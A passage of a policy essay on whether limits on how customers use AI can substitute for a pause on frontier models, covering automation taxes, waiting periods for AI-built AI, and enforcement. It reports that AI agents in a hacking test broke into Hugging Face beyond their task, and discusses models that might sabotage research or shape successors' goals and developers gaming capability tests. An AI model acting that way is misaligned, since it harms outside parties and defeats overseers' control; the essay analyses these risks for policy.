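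They also assume that each sector's harm depends only on whether that sector uses AI. This is true of bad therapy, since a clinic without AI therapists can't harm anyone with them, but not of cyberattacks, which are one of their examples. A hospital that uses no AI still faces attackers who use it, and has given up AI tools that might have helped defend it.

Job losses in one sector also affect others. Call-centre agents who lose their jobs look for work as clerks, so automating call centres does more damage if offices are automating at the same time. The model leaves out this effect because it only adds up the harm in each sector, so it probably understates the benefit of automating sectors one after another.

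Finally, Acemoglu and Lensman measure harm in units of output and treat a small chance of a huge loss like a guaranteed loss equal to its average. They acknowledge that this may not suit existential risk, a point they credit to the economist Chad Jones. Their model is therefore more useful for ranking ordinary uses of AI than for deciding how much risk of extinction to accept.

### Slowing automation to give workers time

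Other economists leave disasters out and ask whether companies automate too quickly for their workers. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue that they do, even by a standard that gives no weight to reducing inequality. A worker replaced by a machine may need years to retrain and find another job. Her income will probably recover in part, but banks won't lend her much against future pay, so she has to cut her spending when she is poorest. The company ignores this when it compares the cost of the machine with the wages it will save. Delaying the machine gives her income when she needs it most, at the expense of people who can more easily wait.

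Beraja and Zorzi fitted their model to US data, including pay by occupation since 1980. In the model, the best policy is a tax on automation that starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over a decade and fades to roughly zero by year 25. The tax lengthens automation's half-life, roughly the time it takes to get halfway, from 16 years to 22. Workers in automated jobs gain the equivalent of 0.80 percent more consumption. Other workers lose 0.19 percent and new generations lose 0.08 percent.

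The overall gain is small, at 0.20 percent, and uncertain, since the working paper, Beraja and Zorzi (2022), had put it at 4 percent. The case for slowing automation somewhat is stronger than any particular estimate of the benefit.

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, support a similar policy with a different argument. They assume that the government cares about how losses are shared, and they study the automation of routine jobs in the United States. They estimate that only 2.7 percent of workers leave such jobs each year, a rate at which half would remain after 26 years. The affected workers' incomes fell by 12 percent between 1985 and 2000. In their model, the best response would have been a tax on automation of 7.5 to 10 percent from 1985 to 1995, falling to 1 percent by 2020 in the version with the fastest phase-out. The tax would have eliminated these workers' losses.

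Lehr and Restrepo also find no gain from slowing technological progress, even if the government doesn't tax automation at all. A 7 percent tax mainly stops automation that would have saved a company less than 7 percent, so the economy loses little. Slower progress makes all automation more expensive, including the kind that saves the most, and it brings in no revenue. Once the best tax is in place, faster progress is always beneficial in their model. The model doesn't include dangerous AI, however, so this finding is an argument against pausing AI to protect jobs, but not against pausing it to prevent catastrophe.

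Both sets of estimates come from decades in which displaced workers could move to jobs that machines couldn't do. If AI learned to do nearly every job, few such jobs would remain, and a temporary tax would only postpone the problem. The economists Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning study such lasting inequality. Lehr and Restrepo describe their work as supporting a permanent tax on technologies that lower wages at the bottom relative to the top, because such a tax can improve the distribution of income in ways that income tax alone can't.

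### Taxes, bans and payments to keep staff

Suppose AI would save one call centre 3 percent of its costs and another 30 percent. A 7 percent tax might persuade the first to keep its human agents while the second automates anyway, whereas a ban would stop both from automating. The tax's main advantage is that it can separate the two companies without officials having to know how much each would save.

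But a tax of this size would do little if AI were extremely cheap. If a human agent costs $5 a call and a chatbot $1, a 7 percent tax raises the chatbot's price to $1.07. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, pay in an automated job falls to the cost of the machine plus the tax, so the agent could keep the job only at $1.07 a call. Keeping the agent's pay at $5 would take a 400 percent tax, which is close to a ban. A legislature that wants to preserve certain jobs, rather than just slow their loss, may therefore need a ban.

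*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) compares bans with other instruments more formally. In its model, two versions of a new technology compete, and either may prove harmful. If one does, the government can ban its use, ban further research on it, tax its use by the amount of harm, or hold those responsible liable for the harm afterwards. The tax always does at least as well as the ban on use, because it lets companies return to the technology if it improves enough to outweigh the harm. Liability often does better still, because it also makes companies consider harm that nobody has yet confirmed.

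The research ban always does worse than the ban on use, because under it companies go on using the harmful technology and nobody is allowed to improve it. This seems to count against a pause that leaves existing models on the market, but Gans's main case assumes that the harm stays the same size as the technology improves, so enough progress can outweigh it. People who want a pause believe that more capable models will be far more dangerous. Liability also has a weakness here, since no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

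Governments could also pay companies to keep workers. In its *Economic Policy Framework* of June 2026, Anthropic proposes tax credits over several years for companies that adopt AI and move affected workers into substantially different roles. Anthropic sells AI, so it has a financial interest in measures that leave customers free to use it. It cites research by Beraja and Zorzi and by Lehr and Restrepo in support, although both pairs mainly study taxes on automation. Anthropic acknowledges that such credits can prop up unproductive companies and attract fraud.

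A retention credit would have the opposite effect to the dismissal rules described earlier, because it would help an existing call centre but not a start-up. A levy on AI use would apply to both, so it would be the hardest of the three measures to avoid by starting a new firm.

If unemployment rose to about 10 percent, Anthropic would go further and support regulations and incentives that manage the pace at which companies displace workers, provided they applied to every firm. It says some taxes might become necessary if unemployment passed its historical peaks, including levies on AI use in particular sectors, though it isn't yet ready to advocate them. Waiting for 10 percent unemployment fits poorly with Beraja and Zorzi's results, in which the tax has most of its effect in the first decade. By the time unemployment reached that level, many companies would already have reorganised around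 AI.

A government could start by changing its existing taxes. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, argue that American taxes favour machines over workers and so encourage too much automation. They estimate that moving from the tax system of the 2010s to the best mix of taxes on capital and labour would raise employment by 4.02 percent. Cutting taxes on labour would be one way to move toward that mix, and would make hiring cheaper without forbidding anyone to use AI.

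### What a ban gives up

The usual objection to restricting AI sector by sector is that governments can't tell good uses of a technology from bad ones in advance. *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer*, an essay from the think tank Economic Innovation Group, gives the example of Theodore Maiman, who invented the laser and a few years later called it "a solution seeking a problem".

The essay is mainly about "so-so" technologies, which displace workers without raising productivity much. Self-checkout is the standard example. Restricting these might make sense, but officials would have to predict whether a tool will replace workers or help them, how much it will raise output, and whether the savings will create jobs elsewhere. They would also have to guess what later inventions might depend on it. The automatic telephone switch put many operators out of work, but it led to the digital switches used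 in modern telecommunications. The largest AI companies, which know far more than their regulators, could also shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals.

This objection is much stronger against bans than against taxes. A uniform tax on automation discourages so-so technologies without anyone identifying them, because companies that gain little from a tool are the first to give it up. Among bans, the objection is strongest against permitted-use lists, which delay good uses that nobody foresaw.

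Waiting can mean much lower output even when it is the right choice. In the first worked example, the disaster has a 20 percent chance of ever happening, and an economy that followed the rule to guard against it would at first produce about 30 percent less than one in which every sector switched.

The model also understates the harm of delay for some people. Acemoglu and Lensman describe a single household that lives forever, so a richer future makes up for a few lost years, but it can't do so for patients who die waiting. The model treats adoption as the step society may be unable to reverse, but in medicine delay can be just as irreversible.

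A list of permitted uses confined to science and medicine would avoid much of this loss. The benefits that the Economic Innovation Group emphasises are nearly all medical, including faster drug discovery, better cancer screening and fewer newborn deaths. The benefits such a list would give up are harder to see, because many of them don't exist yet. Maiman was looking for medical uses of the laser in 1964. A law passed that year to confine lasers to medicine would have allowed his work but kept lasers out of telecommunications and barcode scanners.

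## Whether each option reduces the harms the other is aimed at

Restricting AI use lowers a country's output, and that loss would be easier to justify if the restriction also made a pause unnecessary. For that to happen, serious harm would have to come mainly from companies' commercial use of AI, and permitted uses would have to stay separate from forbidden ones. Developers' own use of their models would also have to be harmless or covered by the law, and losing customers would have to slow the development of stronger models.

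The claim about commercial use is right for some harms and wrong for others. Limits on use can cover a call centre that replaces its agents or a clinic that sells bad therapy by chatbot, because both are customers. But a criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital is already breaking the law, and telling the hospital how it may use AI does nothing to stop the attack. Amodei argues that the risk of such attacks depends on the safeguards that developers build and test. He thinks that whether people lose control of a model also depends on choices that developers make and customers don't: how carefully they train the model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

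A strict permitted-use list does more against criminals than a ban on AI therapists, because it keeps the model away from everyone without permission. Anthropic's Project Glasswing did this with Claude Mythos Preview. But the list works only while nobody steals the model or releases an equally capable one. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems while it was delaying the training of its next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026). Most were presumably minor, but the number gives some idea of how much a developer has to secure.

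### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. During the test, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together.

Rules about which industries customers may use AI in would not have applied to the break-in, because there was no customer. A permitted-use list that covered developers would probably have allowed the test, since most people worried about AI want developers to check models for dangerous hacking skills. Amodei's outline for legislation would require such checks.

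The break-in is also evidence that permitted uses can lead to forbidden ones. A law can approve the purpose people give an agent, but the agent works out its own steps, and these agents did forbidden things during a permitted task. The same could happen at a hospital or drug company that runs agents for an approved purpose. The more independently agents work, the harder it is to predict what they will do from their assigned purpose.

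Legislators could require developers to isolate their agents better, but that would be a safety rule for developers and would apply regardless of their customers' industries. OpenAI says it is strengthening its security and monitoring after the incident. Courts may also deal with such cases afterwards. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

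A pause would have prevented the break-in only if it had begun before OpenAI trained the models involved. A ban on new training that started in July would have let the company keep testing the agents it already had. The version of a pause that requires developers to use every chip to serve customers would have stopped the test, but also the company's safety research.

Restricting how customers use AI also does little about models they can't buy. Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models, so the public has less access to them than even a permitted-use list for science would allow. Its staff can still use some of these models, although the company also postponed the full internal deployment of one. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that, judging by public models alone, someone could argue that the pace of progress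 hasn't changed apart from a jump with Mythos, but he thinks the acceleration is plain once internal models are included. A regulator who monitored only the use of AI in banks and hospitals could easily miss that acceleration.

### Whether lost sales would slow development

Sales pay for computing power. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate when he wrote in 2026. He describes a loop in which more revenue buys more computing power and keeps progress going. A ban on AI therapists would make almost no difference to this revenue, but a list of permitted uses could remove most of the market.

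Developers have other sources of money, however. Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 raised $81 billion, the most on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google can pay for training with its advertising revenue. Investors buy shares in the hope of future profits, and a law that permanently closed most of the economy to AI would weaken that hope, but they may care much less about a short interruption. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced it was delaying its next model, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

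Losing customers could speed up research at first, because developers divide their chips between serving customers and doing research. Suppose a developer uses 60,000 chips to serve customers and 40,000 for research, and doubles its total every year. If the split stays the same, it will have 80,000 research chips after one year and 160,000 after two.

Suppose a permitted-use list halves demand, so that customers need only 30,000 chips from then on, and the lost revenue cuts the growth of the stock to 25 percent a year. Research can have 70,000 chips immediately, 95,000 after one year and about 126,000 after two. Researchers would have more chips than they would without the list for over a year, and fewer after that. The gain would be smaller if the developer couldn't afford to run the spare chips, or was renting them and gave them back.

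The temporary pause proposed by Lifland and colleagues would fill the chips with customers' work so that none are left for research. A use limit that drives customers away would do the opposite and free up chips. Without a limit on what developers do with those chips, dangerous models could arrive slightly sooner. Over several years, lower revenue would probably slow development, but that may come too late if dangerous models are close.

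### AI research as a restricted activity

A legislature could close much of this gap by adding AI development to the list of restricted activities. Developers could still sell their models to hospitals and banks, but the law would slow development by limiting how they used those models to design, train or improve other AI systems. Amodei, Millidge, and Lifland and colleagues have proposed versions of this restriction.

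How much such a rule would slow progress depends on how much AI now contributes to the research. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team examined Anthropic's data on staffing, training computation and model performance, including data on unreleased models. The team also reviewed employee surveys and interviewed about 15 people. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

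The estimate is uncertain. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to messier work. METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers.

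METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI's help accounts for about 80 percent of it. If so, a complete ban on using AI for AI research would cut the pace from 2 times the old rate to roughly 1.2 times, and what now takes Anthropic a year would take 20 months. If the current pace is 1.4 times the old rate, which is the lower estimate, the same progress would take a little under 16 months. Either way, the ban would slow development much more than a brief delay in training does.

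The ban might slow research further still, because AI's effect on the researchers themselves is probably much larger than twofold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that models improve through both more training computation and better algorithms. Call the old growth rates of these two inputs *C* and *A*. If total progress doubles while computation grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve at

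(2(C + A) − C)/A = 2 + C/A

times their old rate. That is 2.5 if computation used to contribute half as much as algorithms, and 3 if it contributed equally, which matches the range Cotra gives.

Finding better algorithms also takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery with no extra computing power takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it, Cotra puts the multiple at about 4 to 9. She raises this to about 10 because each discovery leaves harder ones to find. Staff at Anthropic informally report about 12. If Cotra is right, a ban could push progress below its old pace for a while, since people would be working on harder problems without the AI that helped them get that far.

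Figures from OpenAI suggest that AI's contribution is growing quickly there too. In October 2026, its agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents' success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. People still have to step in on more than half of even the shorter tasks, so a rule that banned only unattended research would leave a lot of AI assistance in place.

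### What a waiting period achieves

None of the main proposals would ban AI research automation completely. Amodei wants the law to make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before they use a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which Amodei says it may lengthen. The Straits Times takes the gap between the two figures as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors. Lifland and colleagues suggest waiting about nine months after a model's training ends.

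During a wait, researchers can go on using the previous model, so they lose only the difference between the two. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast, a wait of *w* days delays the next model by

w × (1 − 1/s)

days, assuming that the next model takes longer than the wait to build. Suppose the new model makes research 20 percent faster. Anthropic's 14 days then delay its successor by just over 2 days, and Amodei's 60 to 90 days by 10 to 15. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the delays are 7 days and 30 to 45 days.

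The formula also shows why a waiting period is better suited to slowing rapid self-improvement than ordinary progress. As s grows, the delay approaches the whole wait, so the rule has the most effect when each model would speed up research enormously. If a new model could otherwise build its successor in a week, even a 14-day wait would be a significant constraint. With a nine-month wait and a new model every few months, no model would help build its immediate successor.

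Waiting periods are also meant to give people time to study a model before it influences the next one. Lifland and colleagues want to delay the point at which an AI system can sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. Fourteen days seems very short for finding out whether a model would do either, but it is better than putting the model to work on its successor the same day.

Anthropic's separate six-week delay in training probably achieves less than a long wait would, since Lifland estimates that it gains only two or three days. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, ABC News reports. Both can be right, because a company can lose much of its lead through a delay that does little to change when dangerous AI arrives.

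A law could instead impose the restriction only once AI sped up research by a set amount, but people already disagree about whether Anthropic has passed the threshold in its own safety policy. That policy counts progress as dramatically accelerated when Anthropic observes or expects it to be twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra thinks METR's figures show that Anthropic has passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models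 rather than what it had observed. A trigger based on expectations lets a regulator act early, but it gives a developer plenty of room to dispute whether the trigger has been met.

Limiting AI research automation would therefore make use limits a much better substitute for a pause, though still an incomplete one. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, and a ban on automated AI research might well have exempted that test. Developers could also keep training larger models designed by people. The limit would not directly help workers whose employers already have a model good enough to replace them.

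### Whether a pause would protect jobs

A pause on more capable models would let existing ones keep spreading through the economy, and employers are a long way from using everything those models can do. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, cites a study which found that over 46 percent of workers could do more than half their tasks faster with GPT-4 once companies had built suitable software around it. A pause when GPT-4 came out in 2023 would still have left employers years of reorganising to do.

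Models have improved a great deal since then. Tawil also describes GDPval, OpenAI's test of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks take a person seven hours on average, and professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote and graded them. On a subset of 220 tasks, the graders rated the work of GPT-5.4, from March 2026, as good as or better than a professional's 83 percent of the time. Workers also have to decide which tasks need doing and deal with colleagues and customers, so doing well on separate tasks isn't the same as doing a job. But an employer can employ fewer people without a model that can do the whole job. In Tawil's example, a shop replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout kiosks and keeps one employee to supervise them.

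A pause protects the work that existing models can't do. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in a Fortune article on AI and white-collar jobs that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found no occupation in the Labor Department's database in which Claude handles every task. Amodei has suggested that if AI takes over 90 percent of a job, people may expand the remaining 10 percent until it fills their time. A pause would help keep that 10 percent for people. In the shop, it would protect the job of the employee who watches the kiosks but not the jobs of the other three cashiers.

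The number of jobs a pause would save therefore depends on why AI hasn't replaced more people already. Tawil describes one group, including Amodei and the economist Anton Korinek, who expect AI to replace much white-collar work within about a decade as it becomes more capable. If employers are waiting for better models, a pause could save many jobs. Another group, including Narayanan and Kapoor, thinks unreliable systems and slow-moving organisations are holding back adoption. If they are right, some unreliability would remain during a pause, but companies would keep reorganising and jobs would keep disappearing gradually.

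Some versions of a pause could make this happen faster, because a developer that had to reserve most of its chips for customers would have a strong incentive to find more customers. A pause would also help workers by giving them longer to retrain before stronger models arrived, but Lehr and Restrepo found that taxing automation is a better way to give them that time than slowing technological progress.

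### Young workers and call centres

The employment figures for 2026 show little sign of mass unemployment. In July, McCrory published an analysis that drew on 18 months of Anthropic's economic research. He found that workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate had fared no worse on unemployment than workers whose jobs contain few. Overall unemployment was 4.2 percent in June, and McCrory didn't expect AI to raise it noticeably within a year. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its chief executive had predicted in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within one to five years.

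Younger workers may be an exception. Tawil cites a November 2025 Stanford preprint that compares employment across age groups and occupations since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. It found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent relative to the comparison group. Employment had not changed for older workers or in unexposed occupations. Other researchers dispute that AI has affected the labour market, and companies could have cut junior hiring for other reasons. McCrory himself notes that companies have been hiring fewer young people in exposed jobs over the past year.

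The two sets of findings can be reconciled because American statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had one doesn't count as an unemployed accountant or programmer. A company that stops hiring beginners but dismisses nobody can therefore shrink an occupation without raising that occupation's unemployment rate. The Hangzhou court's ruling wouldn't help these graduates, because they have no contract for an employer to end.

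Call centres may also offer fewer openings in future. McCrory cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics forecast that customer support jobs in the United States will grow more slowly through 2034. The forecast doesn't show that AI has already cut these jobs, and growth could also slow because companies send calls abroad.

If AI did cause the fall in young people's employment, models much weaker than today's caused it, because the Stanford figures end before any 2026 models came out. A pause now would leave employers with better tools than they had then, so I would not expect it to bring the entry-level jobs back.

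In the long run, a limit on automating AI research could matter more for jobs than a rule on call centres, which would deal with the models that employers already have. According to Lichtenberg, McCrory concedes that his forecast might fail if AI began to automate innovation, because standard economic models then allow for explosive change. A rule that slowed the automation of research would delay models able to do whole jobs.

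The table compares limits on customers' use of AI with a pause on building more capable models.

| Harm | Limits on customers' use | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces people in a protected job | Reduce it, if the rule covers the way employers make the change | Leaves existing models free to do it, but keeps better ones from taking over more tasks |
| AI replaces people in other jobs | No effect from a prohibited-use list; a large effect from a permitted-use list | Same as for protected jobs |
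| Companies hire fewer beginners | Little effect, unless the rule covers headcount or reserves the work for people | Probably doesn't restore jobs already lost; may prevent further losses |
| AI gives bad therapy or teaching | Reduce it directly | Leaves today's systems in use and delays better ones |
| Criminals use AI for attacks | Little effect from sector bans; some from vetting everyone who gets access | Leaves existing models available but holds back stronger ones |
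| Agents escape from a developer's test | No effect | Prevents it only for models that developers haven't yet built |
| AI speeds up AI research | No effect, unless the law also restricts AI development | Depends on whether the pause covers research as well as training |
| People lose control of a far more capable model | Little effect, apart from a possible delay through lost revenue | Reduces the risk for as long as the pause holds |

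## Drawing the lines and enforcing them

Limits on use can reduce harm only if someone can tell a permitted use from a forbidden one. Suppose a statute allows companies to use advanced AI only for medical research, and a health insurer buys access to a general-purpose model. Its researchers ask the model which treatments for back pain keep patients out of hospital. Its claims department asks whether to pay for a particular patient's scan, and its call centre has the model answer the phones. The claims decisions and the calls are illegal under the statute.

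An inspector can't separate research from claims just by reading what the insurer sends to the model. A researcher and a claims examiner may both paste in a patient's age, diagnosis and treatment and ask whether the treatment was necessary. The difference lies in what the insurer does with the answer. To establish that, the inspector would need to see:

- which staff accounts and programs can reach the model, and what each is for
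- the logs of requests and answers
- the claims files, to check whether an answer arrived before the decision
- staffing and workload records

The workload records may be the most useful, because they are hard to explain away. If 40 examiners sign 12,000 decisions in an eight-hour day, each signs 300, or one every 96 seconds. People can't read medical files that fast, so software is probably deciding most of the claims. The inspector would still have to show that the covered model was deciding them, since an insurer may also have simpler programs that approve routine claims by fixed rules.

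Checking the phones is easier, because the inspector can call the insurer and find out whether a person or an AI answers. This wouldn't expose a human agent who reads the model's replies aloud, but the insurer would still be employing a person.

### Compute, capability or price

If the statute covers only "advanced" AI, the inspector must also establish that the insurer's model qualifies. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. The insurer cannot measure this, so it and the inspector would both depend on the developer's figure.

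A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful over time, because ordinary models exceed it as budgets grow and capable models can stay under it as algorithms improve. The bill would have a Commerce Department official review the threshold at least every two years, but the official could only raise it. That makes some sense in a bill about catastrophes, whose sponsors don't want to burden developers of harmless models. But in a law meant to protect call-centre jobs, each increase would exempt more of the cheap models that can answer phones.

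A capability test would be more closely tied to the harm. The rule might cover any model that can handle 80 percent of a sample of customer calls without help. Over time nearly every model would pass, so the rule would cover most AI, which is probably what a legislature protecting jobs would want. If the law instead covered the ten most capable models at any time, the insurer could wait a year or two for its model to drop off the list and then lawfully use it to answer calls. Developers would also have a reason to make their models fail a capability test. Curl and Rozenshtein warn of similar gaming with required safety tests, which developers might tune models to pass without making them safer.

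Price is the easiest of the three to audit, because companies keep accounts. The FRONTIER Act adds duties for developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had revenue above $50 million, and further duties when those figures reach $10 billion and $5 billion respectively. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, as MIRI's researchers estimate, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost less than $4 million in three years, even if chips get no cheaper. A threshold based on a developer's total spending would last longer than one based on the cost of a training run, since the leading companies keep spending more, but it would miss a small firm that copied a large firm's model. A threshold based on what customers pay would be worse, because it would exempt the cheapest AI, which companies would be most tempted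 to use in place of call-centre agents.

A rule that reserves claims decisions for people can avoid these problems by covering software of every size. The legislature would then have to decide how to treat the insurer's old phone menu and the fixed rules that approve routine claims. That is a nuisance, but a much more stable problem than predicting which models will count as advanced in 2030.

### Industry, occupation or task

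American statistical agencies give each business site an industry code for its main activity, and a statute could allow AI only at sites with a code for scientific research. The insurer's headquarters has an insurance code, so its researchers would lose access to the model even though they do the work the law is meant to encourage. The insurer could avoid this by moving them into a subsidiary with a research code. But it could then move the claims software there too and buy back decisions on individual patients' claims as "medical necessity studies". No central agency approves these codes, so the regulator would have to examine the subsidiary's work anyway.

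Occupations are a little harder to fake, because job titles come with pay scales and sometimes licences. But AI has no job title, so if the law bars it from working as a claims examiner, an insurer can call the software a "decision support tool" and rename the remaining examiners "care reviewers".

A rule about tasks would describe the restricted work, such as deciding whether to pay an insurance claim. An insurer's best way around such a rule is to divide the task. The model estimates the probability that a scan was necessary, a spreadsheet rejects every claim below 40 percent, and an employee clicks "confirm". Formally, the model has only produced an estimate, even though that estimate determines which claims are rejected.

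Existing insurance laws don't fully close this gap. California passed a law in 2024 that bars insurers from using AI alone to deny medical benefits, and several states have copied it, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to Regulate Workplace Tech as Automation, Monitoring Spread Across Sectors* (2025). Insurers may be able to satisfy such a law by having an employee click "confirm".

Colorado's new law on automated decisions has a better test for this purpose, which is whether the technology materially influenced a decision about someone's insurance, job, loan or health care. The law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows the technology, but a company that turns someone down must tell them within 30 days what happened and what part the system played, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* People can also ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".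 A ban could use the same test and require similar notices, so that patients could report violations inspectors would miss.

"Materially influenced" can also be too broad. If the insurer's researchers discover that a common back operation doesn't work, and the insurer stops paying for it, permitted research has influenced thousands of claims. The statute would have to distinguish a general finding that people apply to later cases from an answer about one patient. Most cases would be easy to sort this way, but a model could group patients so finely that a finding about "women of 52 with this scan and these three conditions" describes only one customer.

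### Who can see the forbidden use

The legislature could make the insurer responsible for obeying the limit, or the developer that sells the model, or the cloud company whose chips run it. They can observe very different things:

| | Insurer | Developer | Cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | Knows the employee or program | Knows the account | Knows which customer rents the chips |
| What they ask | Can keep every request | Can often read requests, unless the contract prevents it | Normally measures only computing |
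| What happens to the answer | Knows | Doesn't know | Doesn't know |
| How it can stop the use | By changing its own procedures | By refusing requests or closing the account | By cutting off the chips |

Curl and Rozenshtein apply a principle from accident law that puts responsibility on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. They think that for deliberate misuse, this may be the user. In the example, it is clearly the insurer using the AI, since only the insurer knows whether an answer about a scan ended up in a claims file. But the insurer also has the most to gain from hiding it.

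Developers could act as a second check. Their usage policies already restrict some of what customers do. OpenAI's October 2025 policy, for example, prohibited automating high-stakes insurance decisions without human review. A legislature could require developers to enforce terms like these, vet customers as OpenAI does for GPT-Rosalind, and give each approved purpose its own account. The insurer's research account would then have no connection to its phone system, and an inspector could check that without reading any of the insurer's requests.

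Developers can also use a model to classify requests by purpose. Anthropic's economic research already sorts conversations with Claude by job task, so the technique exists, but a company-wide statistic can tolerate errors that an accusation can't. Suppose the insurer's research account sends a million requests a month and 1,000 of them are really claims decisions. A classifier catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It flags

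0.95 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 999,000 = 10,940

requests, of which only 950, or about 9 percent, break the law. If checking each one takes five minutes, one customer keeps about six people busy full-time.

If the insurer runs its whole claims department through the research account, so that 100,000 of the million requests are claims decisions, about 91 percent of the flags are correct. Automated classification is therefore much better at catching large-scale cheating than occasional cheating. That may be enough to protect jobs, because an insurer can't replace many examiners with a tool it uses only occasionally. The classifier would work less well against an insurer that knew how it worked and rewrote its claims as questions about imaginary patients.

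This monitoring would reduce privacy. In the first case, reviewers would open nearly 10,000 legitimate research requests a month, many containing somebody's diagnosis. Developers would also have to keep records that some customers now pay them to delete. The insurer could run a copy of the classifier on its own computers and report only totals, but the inspector would then have to trust that copy.

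Cloud companies would be poor judges of what their customers use AI for. They charge by use, so they already measure calculations, chip hours and electricity, but by those measures an hour of claims work looks much like an hour of research. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that tracking a customer's activity in more detail could expose trade secrets. But cloud companies can cut off a customer immediately, much as a bank freezes an account, which makes them useful for carrying out a regulator's order after an investigation. This power is also dangerous, because officials could use it against companies that the governing party dislikes.

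The most workable division of responsibility would make the insurer liable for the forbidden use, require the developer to keep accounts separate and report obvious violations, and have the cloud company act only when ordered to.

### Counting the jobs that AI has taken

If the law restricts replacing workers with AI, the inspector must also find out why jobs disappeared. Suppose the insurer has 300 call-centre agents and cuts 60 of them in the year it installs the model. In the same year, it loses a tenth of its customers and closes an office. A manager could honestly attribute none of the cuts to AI (because the office closed), 30 of them (because falling business explains the other 30), or all 60 (because the insurer would have kept the office open without the model).

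New York legislators have passed a bill, the AI Labor Information Act, that would make employers report every year on how AI affects their workforce. It covers businesses in the state with more than 50 employees and publicly traded companies of any size, according to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System for Tracking AI-Related…* (2026). Each would estimate how many workers it had displaced or hired, and how many had gained or lost hours, "due in whole or in part" to its use of AI. It would also report the positions it had left unfilled because of AI, the tasks AI performs and any human oversight. Including unfilled positions improves on layoff notices, which miss companies that shrink by not replacing people who leave.

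Under the "in part" wording, the insurer should probably report all 60 jobs. Failing to report could cost it up to $500 a day, or $182,500 a year, a small sum for a large insurer.

Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of 2026 to sign or veto the bill. In September, lawmakers were still urging her to act, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026). If the bill becomes law, the first reports are due on 1 March 2027.

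Critics doubt that the reports would be very informative. David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told National Law Review that most AI tools make workers more productive and don't replace them directly, so employers would count inconsistently. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law warned that totals based on such guesses could mislead lawmakers. He suggested getting data from AI developers instead, which would be more timely but would bring back the privacy problem.

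The figures available so far support the critics. National Law Review reports that more than 160 companies filed New York's revised layoff notices in roughly the first year, and none ticked the box for "technological innovation or automation". Yet SkillSyncer, which tracks layoffs, had recorded 267 rounds by 1 July 2026 and found that AI or automation was explicitly cited as a contributing cause in 56 percent of them. In a Gallup poll published in June, only 1 percent of laid-off workers named AI as the main reason. These sources count different things (companies, rounds of layoffs and people), and a contributing cause is much easier to find than a main one. Even so, a regulator couldn't base a penalty on figures that range from zero to more than half.

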